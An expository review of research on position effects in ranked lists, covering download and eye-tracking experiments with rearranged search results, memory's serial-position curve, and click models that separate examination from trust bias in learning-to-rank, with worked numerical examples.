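# Position effects in ranked outputs: does the order of AI answers shape attention and trust more than their content?

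## Why an item's place in a list can matter

People choose items near the top of a list more often than items further down. Psychologists and economists have recorded this pattern in search results, restaurant menus, ballots and listings of shares. It may also affect how people use AI systems, which often list several answers, candidates or sources. Part of the advantage arises because whoever makes a list usually puts the better items first. The rest is a position effect, the change in what people see, choose or believe when an item's place changes but its content stays the same. A content effect is the change caused by putting a better or worse item in the same place.

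A mailing list for economists shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an item's position from that of its quality. New Economics Papers emails its subscribers lists of about a dozen recent research papers. An algorithm sorts the papers by estimated popularity, and a volunteer editor usually moves the more interesting ones up. The top paper gets 57% more downloads than the average paper, but that figure alone doesn't show whether economists download it because it is the best or because it is on top. In *Being in the Right Place*, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) tested this by sending roughly a third of the alerts in random order for five months, without telling subscribers. In the shuffled lists, whichever paper was on top still got 42% more downloads than average, so most of the top paper's usual advantage came from its position.

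### Four routes from place to choice

An item's place in a list can affect choices in four ways: people stop reading before the end, they take rank as a sign of quality, some places take less effort to choose from, and order changes what people remember and compare. Several of these can affect the same reader at once, but they should produce somewhat different patterns, so researchers can test for them.

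Position can matter because a reader who wants only one good-enough paper can start at the top and stop on finding it, a strategy economists call satisficing. The reader never looks at the items below that point, so they are passed over without being judged. Eye-tracking studies of search pages, which record where people look, provide direct evidence on this. If many readers satisfice, choices should decline gradually down the list, and a strong first item should make readers less likely to choose the items after it.

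Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, looked for these signs in the weekly email of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The email goes to more than 23,000 people and lists about 20 new papers in the order in which staff finished processing them, which is effectively random. The first paper got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. When the first paper had a highly cited economist among its authors, the second paper tended to get fewer views and downloads, as satisficing predicts, although this happened in only five of the weeks studied. Views and downloads fell gradually down the list, but the advantage of first place was much larger than this decline. Feenberg and colleagues therefore favour an explanation they call skimming, in which busy readers glance at a few prominent places and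 skip the rest. The advantage of first place was somewhat smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time.

Readers may also infer quality from rank, judging an item more favourably because of its position. When a system has done the ranking, this is called trust bias. Harris and colleagues reasoned that if subscribers simply believed the list ran from best to worst, the last paper should get the fewest downloads. It got 22–26% more than the paper just above it, so they reject inference from rank as a major explanation. That seems slightly too strong, because a subscriber can believe in the ranking and still notice whatever comes last.

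[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "They reject inference from rank as a major explanation, which seems slightly too strong, since a subscriber can believe in the ranking and still notice whatever comes last."]

In the same study, the shuffled lists drew more downloads overall, perhaps because subscribers noticed that the usual sorting was missing and looked more carefully. If so, they may have been relying on the order before.

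Even if a reader infers nothing from rank, the top item takes less effort to choose. It needs no scrolling, and it can serve as a default when further thought does not seem worthwhile. Tiredness adds to this advantage. In a study of long ballots that Harris and colleagues review, Augenblick and Nicholson found that voters more often abstained, picked the default option or favoured the first-listed candidate in contests further down the ballot. But effort need not rise steadily down a page. When subscribers downloaded several papers from one email, they worked straight down the list in 67% of cases and straight up in 3–6%. In the remaining 27–30% they moved in both directions, which suggests that the ends of a list stand out and people return to them.

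The favoured place also depends on the setting. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, reviews studies in which people favour items at the ends of menus, products in the middle of supermarket shelves, middle answers in multiple-choice tests, and the first candidate listed on ballots. Bar-Hillel attributes the preference for the middle largely to middle items being easier to reach, physically or mentally. Thoma and co-authors disagree in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, citing evidence that the preference varies with how pleasant the items are. They think it more plausible that people follow a rule of thumb that the best things are in the middle.

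### Memory and the serial-position curve

The effect of order on memory has the longest experimental record. In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock showed 103 students lists of 10 to 40 words, one word every one or two seconds, and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* reports that recall was high for the first three or four words (the primacy effect) and the last eight (the recency effect), and about equally low for the words in between. A graph of this pattern is called the serial-position curve.

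In *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined*, Tarnow calculates from Murdock's data that students recalled the first word 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as the worst-remembered word in the middle. For 20-word lists, the ratio was 2.4 when the words were presented at two seconds each and 3.3 at one second each. Students recalled between 6.4 and 8.5 words per list on average, so they did not recall most of the words in the longer lists.

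Primacy and recency seem to have different causes. In the experiment reported in *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, participants rehearsed aloud. They repeated the early words more than the others, which would explain primacy. They also recalled well the words they had been repeating just before the test, which would explain recency. In 1966, Glanzer and Cunitz had soldiers count aloud before recalling a list, and found that thirty seconds of counting eliminated recency but left primacy almost unchanged. Tarnow disputes the standard model of memory stores that psychologists built on such results, but not the shape of the recall curve.

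*The Developmental Influence of Primary Memory Capacity on Working Memory* describes an experiment in which Ward and colleagues tested adults on lists of one to 15 items. Recall hardly varied by place in lists of up to five items, but the curve bowed clearly from six items onward. It also matters whether people hear or read the list. In the experiments in *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall*, people who began their recall with the first word showed an extended recency advantage for words they had heard, and little or none for words they had read. Three short written answers are therefore unlikely to produce the classic curve, while ten options read aloud are more likely to.

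Murdock's students had to remember words they could no longer see, while someone reading a menu or a page of links can look back at any time, so choices may not follow the same curve as recall. Murphy, Hofacker and Mizerski (2006) tested this in *Primacy and recency effects on clicking behavior*, using two field experiments with links on a website. Two earlier articles had reported that clicks fell with each step down the list. Murphy and colleagues confirmed the first link's advantage but also found that clicking rose again at the end of the list.

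That rise could have come from visitors who looked first at the bottom of the menu. Hofacker and Murphy (2009), in *Consumer web page search, clicking behavior and reaction time*, tested this on a restaurant's site with more than 40,000 visitors, using response times that web servers routinely record. They concluded that visitors more likely chose the last links because those were still fresh in short-term memory.

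Primacy should appear when people decide as they read, stop once satisfied, or trust the ranking. Recency requires people to reach the end of the list, and it should be strongest when they decide straight afterwards. A delay should weaken recency more than primacy. The NBER data offer only limited real-world evidence that delay weakens recency. Last place brought a clear gain in views and downloads but no statistically significant gain in citations, which come months or years later. However, the basic estimate for citations was about 10%, the same as for views, with a much wider margin of error.

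### When following the rank is reasonable

A position effect can result from a sensible decision to trust the order. Suppose a system offers two answers and puts the better one first 80% of the time. The better answer saves the user ten minutes more than the worse one, and checking both takes three minutes and always reveals which is better. A user who takes the top answer without checking gets the worse one a fifth of the time and so loses two minutes on average, which is less than the three minutes checking would take.

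In general, if *p* is the chance that the top item is the better one, *d* is the difference in value between the items and *c* is the effort of checking in the same units, trusting the order is better than checking when (1 − *p*) × *d* is smaller than *c*. If the ranker in the example is right only 60% of the time, trusting it wastes four minutes on average, and checking becomes worthwhile. Checking also becomes worthwhile if a wrong choice wastes an hour instead of ten minutes. The case for trust is also weaker when firms pay for high places, because rank is then a less reliable guide to quality.

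Harris and colleagues use a similar rule, in which a subscriber downloads a paper if its expected value is at least as great as the effort of downloading it. The expected value combines what the title and abstract reveal with a guess about the quality that only the full paper would show. Rank can inform that guess, so it should matter more when the title and abstract reveal little.

If a researcher secretly shuffles a list that is normally well sorted, sensible readers will keep favouring the top, and the researcher will record a position effect. Those readers acted reasonably given what they knew. To show that they made a mistake, the researcher would also need to show that they had reason to doubt the order, or that checking it would have been worth the effort.

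### Separating place from content

Counterbalancing, the standard way to separate the effects of position and content, means showing the same items in different orders, at random or in turn. The smallest case has two items and two orders. In this invented example, half the readers, chosen at random, see one order and the rest see the other, and each reader picks one item.

| Order shown | Readers who choose A | Readers who choose B |
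|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 80% | 20% |
| B first, A second | 60% | 40% |

Someone who saw only the top row would find A ahead by 60 percentage points and might attribute the whole lead to its quality. The second row shows that part of the lead comes from position. A's share falls from 80% to 60% when it moves from first to second place, so the position effect is 20 points. The top slot attracts 80% of readers when A fills it and 40% when B does, so the content effect is 40 points. Together, the two effects make up the 60-point lead. A position effect of 20 points also means that the order decides the choice for at least one reader in five.

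An experiment on a longer list has to test more orders, and the orders chosen limit what it can show. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) gave each of 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu. One was a baseline, one reversed the order within each category, and two swapped the dishes in the middle of each category with those at the ends. In the comparison between the ends and the middle, dishes at the ends took 56% of the choices. First and last place did about equally well, with the top half of the lists taking 50.5% of choices and the bottom half 49.5%.

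Dayan and Bar-Hillel then repeated the test in a Tel Aviv café with 951 real orders and found a similar advantage, 55%, for items at the ends of the lists. The top half of the lists took 59% of orders, but this isn't clear evidence of primacy. The café used only the usual menu and an inside-out version. Without a reversed menu, the same dishes stayed in the top half throughout, and they may have been more popular anyway. Dayan and Bar-Hillel rightly draw no conclusion about the effect of place from this result.

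Researchers can use counterbalancing to measure the size of each effect, but how the two compare depends on which items they pick. Suppose B in the invented example is replaced with C, an item almost as good as A, and 62% of readers choose A when it comes first and 42% when it comes second. The position effect is still 20 points, but the content effect falls to 4, because the top slot attracts 62% of readers when it holds A and 58% when it holds C. The position effect is now five times the content effect, whereas with B it was half the content effect, even though readers respond to position exactly as before.

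A claim that order matters "more than content" is therefore incomplete unless we know how much the items differed in quality. On the economists' mailing list, sorting the papers raised the top paper's advantage only from 42% to 57%, but the papers on each list came from the same subfield and an editor had already selected them. Content could have mattered much more in a list that mixed strong papers with irrelevant ones.

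## Laboratory studies of search pages with rearranged results

A paper low in a shuffled email may lose downloads because subscribers read its title and passed it over, or because they never read the title. Search engine researchers can use eye-tracking to tell these two explanations apart. From 2005 onwards, several groups secretly reordered the results on search pages and recorded people's eye movements. The recordings let researchers separate examination, which is whether a person looks at a result at all, from how the person then judges it.

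### What an eye-tracker records

Most eye-trackers in these studies film the eyes and use reflections from the cornea to work out where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes rest on one spot for about 200 to 300 milliseconds, in what researchers call a fixation, and then jump to the next, taking in almost nothing during the jump. To analyse a search page, researchers draw an invisible box around each result's snippet (the title and short extract people use to judge a result before opening it) and count the result as viewed if at least one fixation falls inside its box.

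Eye tracking is accurate enough to show which result someone is reading, but not which words. In *Eyetracking in Online Search*, Granka, Feusner and Lorigo report a typical error of 32 to 53 pixels on a 17-inch screen, where a line of text is about 10 pixels high.

A fixation also doesn't show what the person thought of the text, and people can notice a result from the corner of the eye without fixating on it. The studies below use different minimums for how long a look must last to count, from 50 milliseconds to one second, so their viewing rates are not strictly comparable. Samples are small because participants have to sit in front of the equipment.

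### Swapped and reversed results at Cornell

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known experiment, in which 34 students at Cornell University were asked to answer ten questions using Google. The researchers got usable eye recordings from 29 of them. Five questions were navigational and required the students to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. The other five were informational and required them to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students typed their own queries.

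The students' viewing dropped sharply below the sixth result, where most screens ended. They looked at the first two snippets almost immediately and about equally often, but clicked the first far more. So they could not have been choosing the first result merely because it was the only one they saw. Google might have put the better result first, or the students might have trusted its ranking.

To find out which, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and divided them into three groups. One group saw Google's normal results, another saw them with the top two swapped, and the third saw all the results on the page in reverse order. A server between the students and Google made the changes and removed the advertisements. None of the students said afterwards that they had suspected anything. Only 16 produced usable eye recordings, six in the normal group and five in each of the others.

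People who had not taken part then judged how relevant each snippet was. The table below combines the normal and swapped groups and shows the number of pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' view of the top two snippets | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 | 83% |
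| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 | 63% |

The more relevant snippet got 94% of these clicks when it came first and 38% when it came second, a position effect of about 57 percentage points. The first result got 94% of clicks when it was the more relevant snippet and 63% when it was the less relevant one, a content effect of about 32 points. By this rough measure, position mattered more than content. However, the counts are small, and the top and bottom rows mostly contain different pairs of snippets. Both results also came from the top of Google's ranking, so they may not have differed much in quality.

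Reversing the whole page made the difference in quality larger, and the students responded: the average position of their clicks moved from 2.7 in the normal order to 4.0 in the reversed order. If they had kept choosing the same results on a ten-result page, the average would have moved to about 8.3, so the actual shift was roughly a quarter of that size. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the experiment, adds that judges rated the results clicked in the reversed order as less relevant on average.

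Students also spent longer looking over the snippets on the reversed page, an average of 10.9 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for the normal order and 5.8 seconds when only the top two results were swapped, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007). *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) found that students given worse rankings examined them more closely but still had a lower success rate. The two research papers share several authors, and the newspaper's description of 22 students, ten questions and the same rearrangements matches the second phase of the Cornell work, so they are best counted as one experiment.

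Pan and colleagues conclude that students had substantial trust in Google's ranking. Joachims and colleagues said the same in 2005, but in 2007 they concluded only that a result's position substantially influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture.

The caution seems right, because students who view two snippets equally on average do not necessarily compare them before each choice. In the first phase, students had looked at the second snippet before only 57% of their clicks on the first result. The tracker missed some looks (it recorded no earlier look at the top result in 9% of clicks on that result), but probably too few to account for the other 43%. A student who stops at the first acceptable result would produce much the same pattern of clicks as one who compares both results and defers to Google. To isolate trust, the analysis would have to include only pages on which the student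 had looked at both snippets before clicking.

The students also responded to content. When they skipped a result and clicked one below it, the judges preferred the lower one about 81% of the time. Two judges who each had a preference agreed with each other only slightly more often, about 90% of the time.

### Moving the best result down the page

Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, moved the best result for each task, which they called the target, and left most of the page unchanged. The 18 participants with usable data were aged 18 to 50, and each did twelve tasks, half navigational and half informational. The target appeared in first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth place, and they counterbalanced the tasks across these positions. Participants started from a ready-made query. The table gives the share who looked at the target, and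 the share who clicked it, on their first visit to the page.

| Target's place | Navigational: looked | Navigational: clicked | Informational: looked | Informational: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

Tasks took significantly longer when the target was lower down. People looked at more results, 3.5 on average when the target was first and 6.1 when it was eighth, but they still often failed to reach it. Averaged over both kinds of task, the share who clicked it fell from 84% to 11%.

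Much of that decline came from participants not looking at the target, but the informational tasks also provide the best evidence in these studies that position affects judgement. When the target was in fourth place, 16 of the 18 participants looked at it but only three clicked it. When it was in second place, 17 looked and six clicked. Participants looked at targets for about as long in informational tasks as in navigational ones, so haste does not explain the difference. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people trusted the search engine's ranking and tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant.

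That explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of task. A title or web address often identifies a homepage, so someone looking for one can recognise it anywhere on the page. Someone looking for a fact usually has to open a page to be sure it contains the fact, and so has more reason to rely on rank. Cutrell and Guan (2007) found in a companion paper, *What are you looking for?*, that longer snippets improved performance on informational tasks and worsened it on navigational ones, so what people can learn from a snippet also matters.

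However, the other nine results were genuine search results for the same query, and some of them may have looked likely to contain the answer. People who click a plausible result above the target are sometimes just starting with the nearest reasonable option, so the click is not clear evidence that they trust rank over their own judgement.

### Reversed lists in Dublin and Hamburg

Two other groups reversed whole pages of results, and they disagree about how far a result's content can make up for a low position. In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) had 30 science students in Dublin answer 16 computer science questions on an imitation of Google. Half the lists were in the normal order and half in reverse, and the study did not use eye-tracking. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018)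 repeated Pan and colleagues' design with eye-tracking, new questions and 25 students in Hamburg.

| Share of first clicks | Dublin | Hamburg |
|---|---|---|
| Google's top result, shown first | 70% | about 80% |
| Google's top result, shown last | 10% | about 50% |
| Google's tenth result, shown first | 41% | 10% at most |

In the Dublin study, the best result lost 60 percentage points when it was moved from top to bottom, while the top position lost only 29 when it held the worst result. In the Hamburg study, content had the larger effect, at least 70 points compared with about 30 for position.

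The Hamburg students studied the reversed page more closely, as those at Cornell had. They spent 37.6 seconds on it, compared with 16.5 seconds on the normal page and 23.4 on the swapped one. They gave the top two snippets about as much attention in all three conditions, whatever these contained, but their clicks did not follow the same pattern. In a statistical model by Schultheiß and colleagues, position predicted where students looked better than relevance did, with an F statistic (a measure of how clearly a factor stands out from random variation) of 7.5 against 3.6. Relevance was a far stronger predictor of clicks than position, at 33.7 against 8.3.

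These figures probably overstate the effect of relevance somewhat. The students rated the snippets after each task, when they had already opened some of the pages and might know which one held the answer. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this more valid than using outside judges, and it captures what each student found relevant. But a student who has just found the answer on a page is likely to rate its snippet highly, which strengthens the link between relevance and clicks. The ratings do not affect the raw click shares, which show that about half the students in the reversed condition clicked the last result.

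Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. The Hamburg students could not type a new query, and half their tasks required a particular page, so they had good reason to read to the bottom. The Dublin students could run as many queries as they liked. Their questions included who invented the programming language Java, which several pages could presumably answer. When other students ranked a sample of the Dublin results in shuffled order, some lists had one outstanding result and others had several good ones. If several results will do, choosing the top one does little harm even when it is not the best. Schultheiß and colleagues add that most of their students were studying library and information management or related subjects, and that people may have become better at searching over the intervening decade.

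Keane and colleagues also doubt that trust in Google is needed to explain the bias. They argue that their students behaved more like satisficers, stopping at the first good-enough result. They point to earlier work by two of the same researchers, in which people favoured the top results even in plain text lists. That weakens the case that trust in a particular search engine causes the bias, although people may assume that any list of results runs from best to worst.

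### One relevant result among nine irrelevant ones

In *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) at the University of Waterloo built search pages with one relevant result, placed anywhere from first to tenth, and nine that were clearly irrelevant to the question. The relevant result's snippet did not give away the answer, so people had to click to get it. Twenty-four students used a desktop computer and 11 used a phone. All typed their own queries to answer 12 simple factual questions, such as how many chapters *The Art of War* has.

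On the desktop, 79% of students clicked the relevant result when it was first and 21% when it was tenth. Nearly all the others typed a new query. Position mainly affected whether students saw the result. Those who looked at it for at least a second clicked it 88% of the time, and this rate did not decline down the page. Those who looked for less than a fifth of a second or not at all clicked it in only one of 75 cases.

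The 88% figure is slightly too high, because people tend to linger on a result they are about to click, so counting only long looks favours results that get clicked. Counting every look of at least a fifth of a second lowers the figure to 80%. Also, only about five students clicked the relevant result when it was in tenth place, so a moderate effect on judgement could have gone undetected there.

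Abualsaud and Smucker also looked at why people stop reading. They divided the desktop users into 11 "exhaustive" searchers, who made many fixations, and 13 "economic" ones, who made fewer. Economic searchers rarely looked below the seventh result, where the screen ended, while exhaustive searchers usually did. People also gave up sooner after typing a vague query, starting a new one after 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 seconds otherwise. They seem to have sensed that a vague query was unlikely to work, which would make skipping the lower results a sensible use of time. On phones, only three results fitted on the screen, but most people scrolled to about the fifth.

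Abualsaud and Smucker note that their results do not refute those from Cornell. They tested whether people recognise the only useful result on a page. The Cornell students often had to choose between two results that both looked useful, and rank can influence that kind of choice more.

### Small samples and newer pages

The four experiments that combined eye-tracking with rearranged results produced usable recordings from 94 people in total, only five of whom saw the reversed page at Cornell. Except in Guan and Cutrell's study, the participants were students, many of them young and at ease with search engines. Older or less practised searchers might read further, give up sooner or rely more on the ranking. The effect of position on where people look is still fairly secure, because four laboratories found it with different tasks and search engines. Estimates of how position affects judgement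 vary, and these samples are too small to settle the question.

Search pages have also changed since these experiments, which used plain lists of ten results, usually with the advertisements removed. Search engines now mix in products, pictures, videos and news. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva, 2025) presents recordings of 47 people using 2,776 Google pages for shopping queries, with the advertisements left in. Product advertisements near the top left or top right drew a larger share of looks than earlier work had suggested, but 82% of clicks went to non-advertisement results. The study did not rearrange the results, and only one person saw each page, so the recordings cannot separate the effect of position from that of content.

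People still tend to read newer lists from top to bottom. In *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study of product lists, people took longer to reach items further down and looked less often at items towards the middle of the list than at those near the start. Items with unusual pictures drew steady attention wherever they appeared, so a striking item can partly make up for a low position.

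However, the pattern depends on the layout. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) reports that assumptions drawn from web search fail for carousels, which are rows of items that people scroll sideways. It also cites an earlier study of image search in which people favoured the middle of an irregular grid. If an AI system shows its suggestions as a row of cards, the first one may therefore not have the advantage it would have in a list.

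Experiments that rearranged ordinary lists of results suggest that position strongly affects what people look at. Its effect on how they judge the results they have seen is probably smaller, and is still disputed. In the Waterloo study, where only one result was useful, almost all of the loss from a low position came from people not seeing that result. In Guan and Cutrell's informational tasks, moving the target from first to fourth position hardly changed the share of people who looked at it, but reduced the share who clicked it from 89% to 17%. The most likely reason for the difference is that rank influences judgement mainly when several results look plausible and the snippets do not show which is best.

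## Click logs and the models that separate being seen from being trusted

Each eye-tracking experiment recorded a few dozen people at most. Search companies have records of millions of searches, but these click logs usually include only the results each person received, their order and any clicks, not what the person looked at. To infer that, researchers fit a click model, which is a simple theory of how people click, to the log. Companies mainly want to learn which results are good so that they can rank them better, and this requires estimating how much a result's position contributed to its clicks.

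### Clicks as looking followed by choosing

The simplest theory in wide use is the position-based model. Number the places on the page, or slots, from the top, and let *k* stand for a slot's number. Let *e*ₖ be the chance that a person examines slot *k*. Let *r* be the relevance of the item there, meaning the chance that a person who looks at it wants to click it. Then:

chance of a click = *e*ₖ × *r*

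If half of all searchers look at slot 4, and half of those who look want to click the item there, it gets clicks in 25% of searches.

This formula assumes that whether people look at a slot depends only on its number, not on the item there or its neighbours. It also assumes that once someone has looked at an item, its position makes no further difference. In this model, the whole position effect therefore comes from examination and none of it from trust bias. Neither assumption is quite true, but Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, still treat the model as foundational because it is simple and works well.

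### Estimating examination with random swaps

A click log gives only the product of *e*ₖ and *r*. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separate the two by swapping results at random. Suppose people click a search engine's top result in 40% of searches when it stays in slot 1, and in 10% when the engine swaps it into slot 5. Under the position-based model, the first figure is *e*₁ × *r* and the second is *e*₅ × *r*. Because *r* is the same in both, dividing 10% by 40% cancels it and leaves *e*₅/*e*₁ = 0.25, so people are a quarter as likely to look at slot 5 as at slot 1. Swaps give only relative values, but those are enough to improve a ranking.

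Joachims and colleagues tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with the one in a randomly chosen slot among the first 21. The estimated chance that users examined a result fell down the page to about 12% of its level in the top slot. The real fall may be gentler, because the researchers blended the noisy swap data with each slot's ordinary click rate, which falls partly as the results get worse.

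Swaps also make the page worse for the people using it. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect at Google in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. Their score averages one divided by the rank of the clicked result, so it drops when people click further down the page. Shuffling the top three results in email search lowered the score by 13.9%, and shuffling the top five in file search lowered it by 31.0%. Swapping only the top two lowered it by 6.8% in email search and 12.4% in file search, while swapping neighbours further down made no statistically significant difference.

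Neighbour swaps are enough to compare distant slots, because *e*₃/*e*₁ equals *e*₂/*e*₁ multiplied by *e*₃/*e*₂. Wang and colleagues found that estimates built this way closely matched those from full shuffling. This agreement gives some support to the position-based model, because different pairs of slots hold items of different average quality, so the two methods could have disagreed.

A company that has run several ranking algorithms will have shown the same result in different slots for the same query. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses these unplanned swaps in the logs to estimate how likely users are to examine each slot, without disturbing anyone's search.

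### Training a ranker on weighted clicks

Once a company has estimated *e*ₖ, it can correct its log by counting each click 1/*e*ₖ times, a method called inverse weighting. If people look at a slot a quarter of the time, each click there counts as four, because for every person who clicked, about three others would have clicked had they looked. Under the position-based model, the correction is exact on average, because *e*ₖ × *r* × 1/*e*ₖ = *r*.

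The corrected clicks can then train a ranker, a program that scores results using features such as how well their words match the query. The training procedure multiplies how far down the ranker would put each clicked result by that click's weight, adds these up over the log, and adjusts the ranker to reduce the total. It doesn't treat an unclicked result as bad, since the person may never have seen it.

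Joachims and colleagues trained a ranker in this way on 21 days of clicks from the science search engine. They tested it by interleaving, which merges two rankers' results into one list and records which ranker's results attract more clicks. The new ranker won 87 comparisons, lost 48 and tied 83 against the hand-tuned ranker that had produced the log. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Correcting for position therefore made the ranker better at identifying the content people wanted. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) also found that a corrected ranker beat an uncorrected one at eBay.

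Inverse weighting works best with plenty of data. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranker trained without weights hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, because the extra clicks repeated the same bias. The weighted ranker kept improving, but with few clicks it did worse than the unweighted one, because a stray click on a slot that only a tenth of people look at counts ten times. Capping the largest weights helped. Overestimating how often people look at low slots was also safer than underestimating it.

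### Good results that hide the ones below

In the position-based model, a strong first result takes no clicks away from the second. The cascade model drops that assumption. The reader starts at the top, judges each item in turn and stops at the first click. An item in slot 3 gets a click only if the reader has rejected both items above it:

chance of a click in slot 3 = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × *r*₃

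This formula expresses satisficing, where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the relevances of the items in the first three slots. If the item in slot 2 has a relevance of 0.5, it gets clicks in 10% of searches when the item above it has a relevance of 0.8, and in 40% when that item has a relevance of 0.2. Its position is the same in both cases, so a slot has no fixed effect of its own.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and recorded how clicks changed. They compared four explanations of position bias, including that attention declines steadily down the page and that some users click the top result whatever it is. The cascade model fitted best for the early ranks, and the simple position models did not explain the data well.

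The cascade model is less plausible for results further down the page. It assumes that people keep reading until they click, so on a page of poor results nearly everyone would reach the bottom, but eye-tracking studies found that many people stop where the screen ends. It also allows only one click per search. Later models relax both assumptions but have more values to estimate. The choice of model matters in practice. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) points out that the position-based model gives inaccurate estimates of examination when people read in a cascade.

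### Adding trust to the formula

Both models assume that people judge an item in the same way wherever they find it. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, let place affect the judgement too. In their model an item either is or isn't relevant to the person searching, and *r* is now the chance that it is. If a person examines a relevant item in slot *k*, the chance of a click is *p*ₖ. If the item is irrelevant, the chance is *q*ₖ. So:

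chance of a click = *e*ₖ × [*p*ₖ × *r* + *q*ₖ × (1 − *r*)]

Setting *p*ₖ to 1 and *q*ₖ to 0 in every slot gives the position-based model again. If people trust the ranking, *p*ₖ or *q*ₖ will be higher near the top.

The invented example below shows how much this can matter. A fairly weak item is in slot 1, where people always look and often click irrelevant items. A better item is in slot 4, where half of people look and those who do are less likely to click irrelevant items.

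| | Slot 1 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of examination, *e* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of clicking a relevant item, *p* | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of clicking an irrelevant item, *q* | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| True relevance of the item, *r* | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Click rate | 0.565 | 0.25 |
| Click rate divided by *e* | 0.565 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after the trust correction | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The click rate is 1 × (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.7) = 0.565 in slot 1 and 0.5 × (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.25 in slot 4. Dividing by the chance of examination raises the slot 4 figure to 0.5, which is still below the 0.565 for the weaker item in slot 1. A ranker trained on these corrected figures would keep the two items in the wrong order.

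The trust correction works because the click rate within one slot rises linearly with relevance, *r*. The line starts at *e*ₖ × *q*ₖ, the click rate of an item that is never relevant, and rises by *e*ₖ × (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) as *r* goes from 0 to 1. Subtracting the starting point from the click rate and dividing by the rise recovers *r*. This gives (0.565 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.3 in slot 1 and (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.5 in slot 4.

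Vardasbi and colleagues set out this correction in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) and proved that inverse weighting alone cannot remove trust bias. In the example, an item with no relevance would still get clicks 40% of the time in slot 1. Multiplying 0.40 by a positive weight never gives zero, so the 0.40 has to be subtracted before weighting.

Agarwal and colleagues had used a simpler method. It multiplies the usual weight by *p*ₖ/(*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ), the chance that a clicked item is relevant if half of all items are. In the example, it gives 0.40 for slot 1 and 0.45 for slot 4, which puts the items in the right order but understates the difference between them.

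The subtraction works only if the estimates of trust are accurate, a weakness that *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) examines. If the true *q* in slot 1 were 0.40 but a company estimated it at 0.30, the company would estimate the weaker item's relevance at 0.41 instead of 0.3.

The same formula lets us compare the effects of position and content. Moving the weaker item from slot 1 to slot 4 would cut its click rate from 56.5% to 17%, a position effect of 39.5 percentage points. Replacing it in slot 1 with the better item would raise the click rate from 56.5% to 67.5%, a content effect of 11 points. If users looked at slot 4 less often but trusted it just as much, the weaker item's click rate would fall to about 28%, so reduced trust accounts for the remaining 11 points or so of the drop.

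### Estimates of trust from Google's logs

Agarwal and colleagues collected two weeks of searches from May 2018 in Gmail and Google Drive, covering millions of queries. They fitted the trust model to the first week and tested it on the second. Only the owner of a mailbox can say whether an email was the right one, so nobody had labelled the results as relevant or irrelevant. They therefore estimated relevance together with the model's other unknown values, using a statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts with guesses for all the unknown values and uses them to calculate, for each result, how likely it is that the person looked at it and that it was relevant. It then recalculates the values from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values settle.

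For example, suppose that in the position-based model a result has a relevance of 0.5, meaning that half the people who examine it click on it, and that people examine its slot half the time. In a quarter of all searches, the person examines the result but doesn't click, and in half, the person never examines it. If the result gets no click, the chance that the person examined it is therefore one in three.

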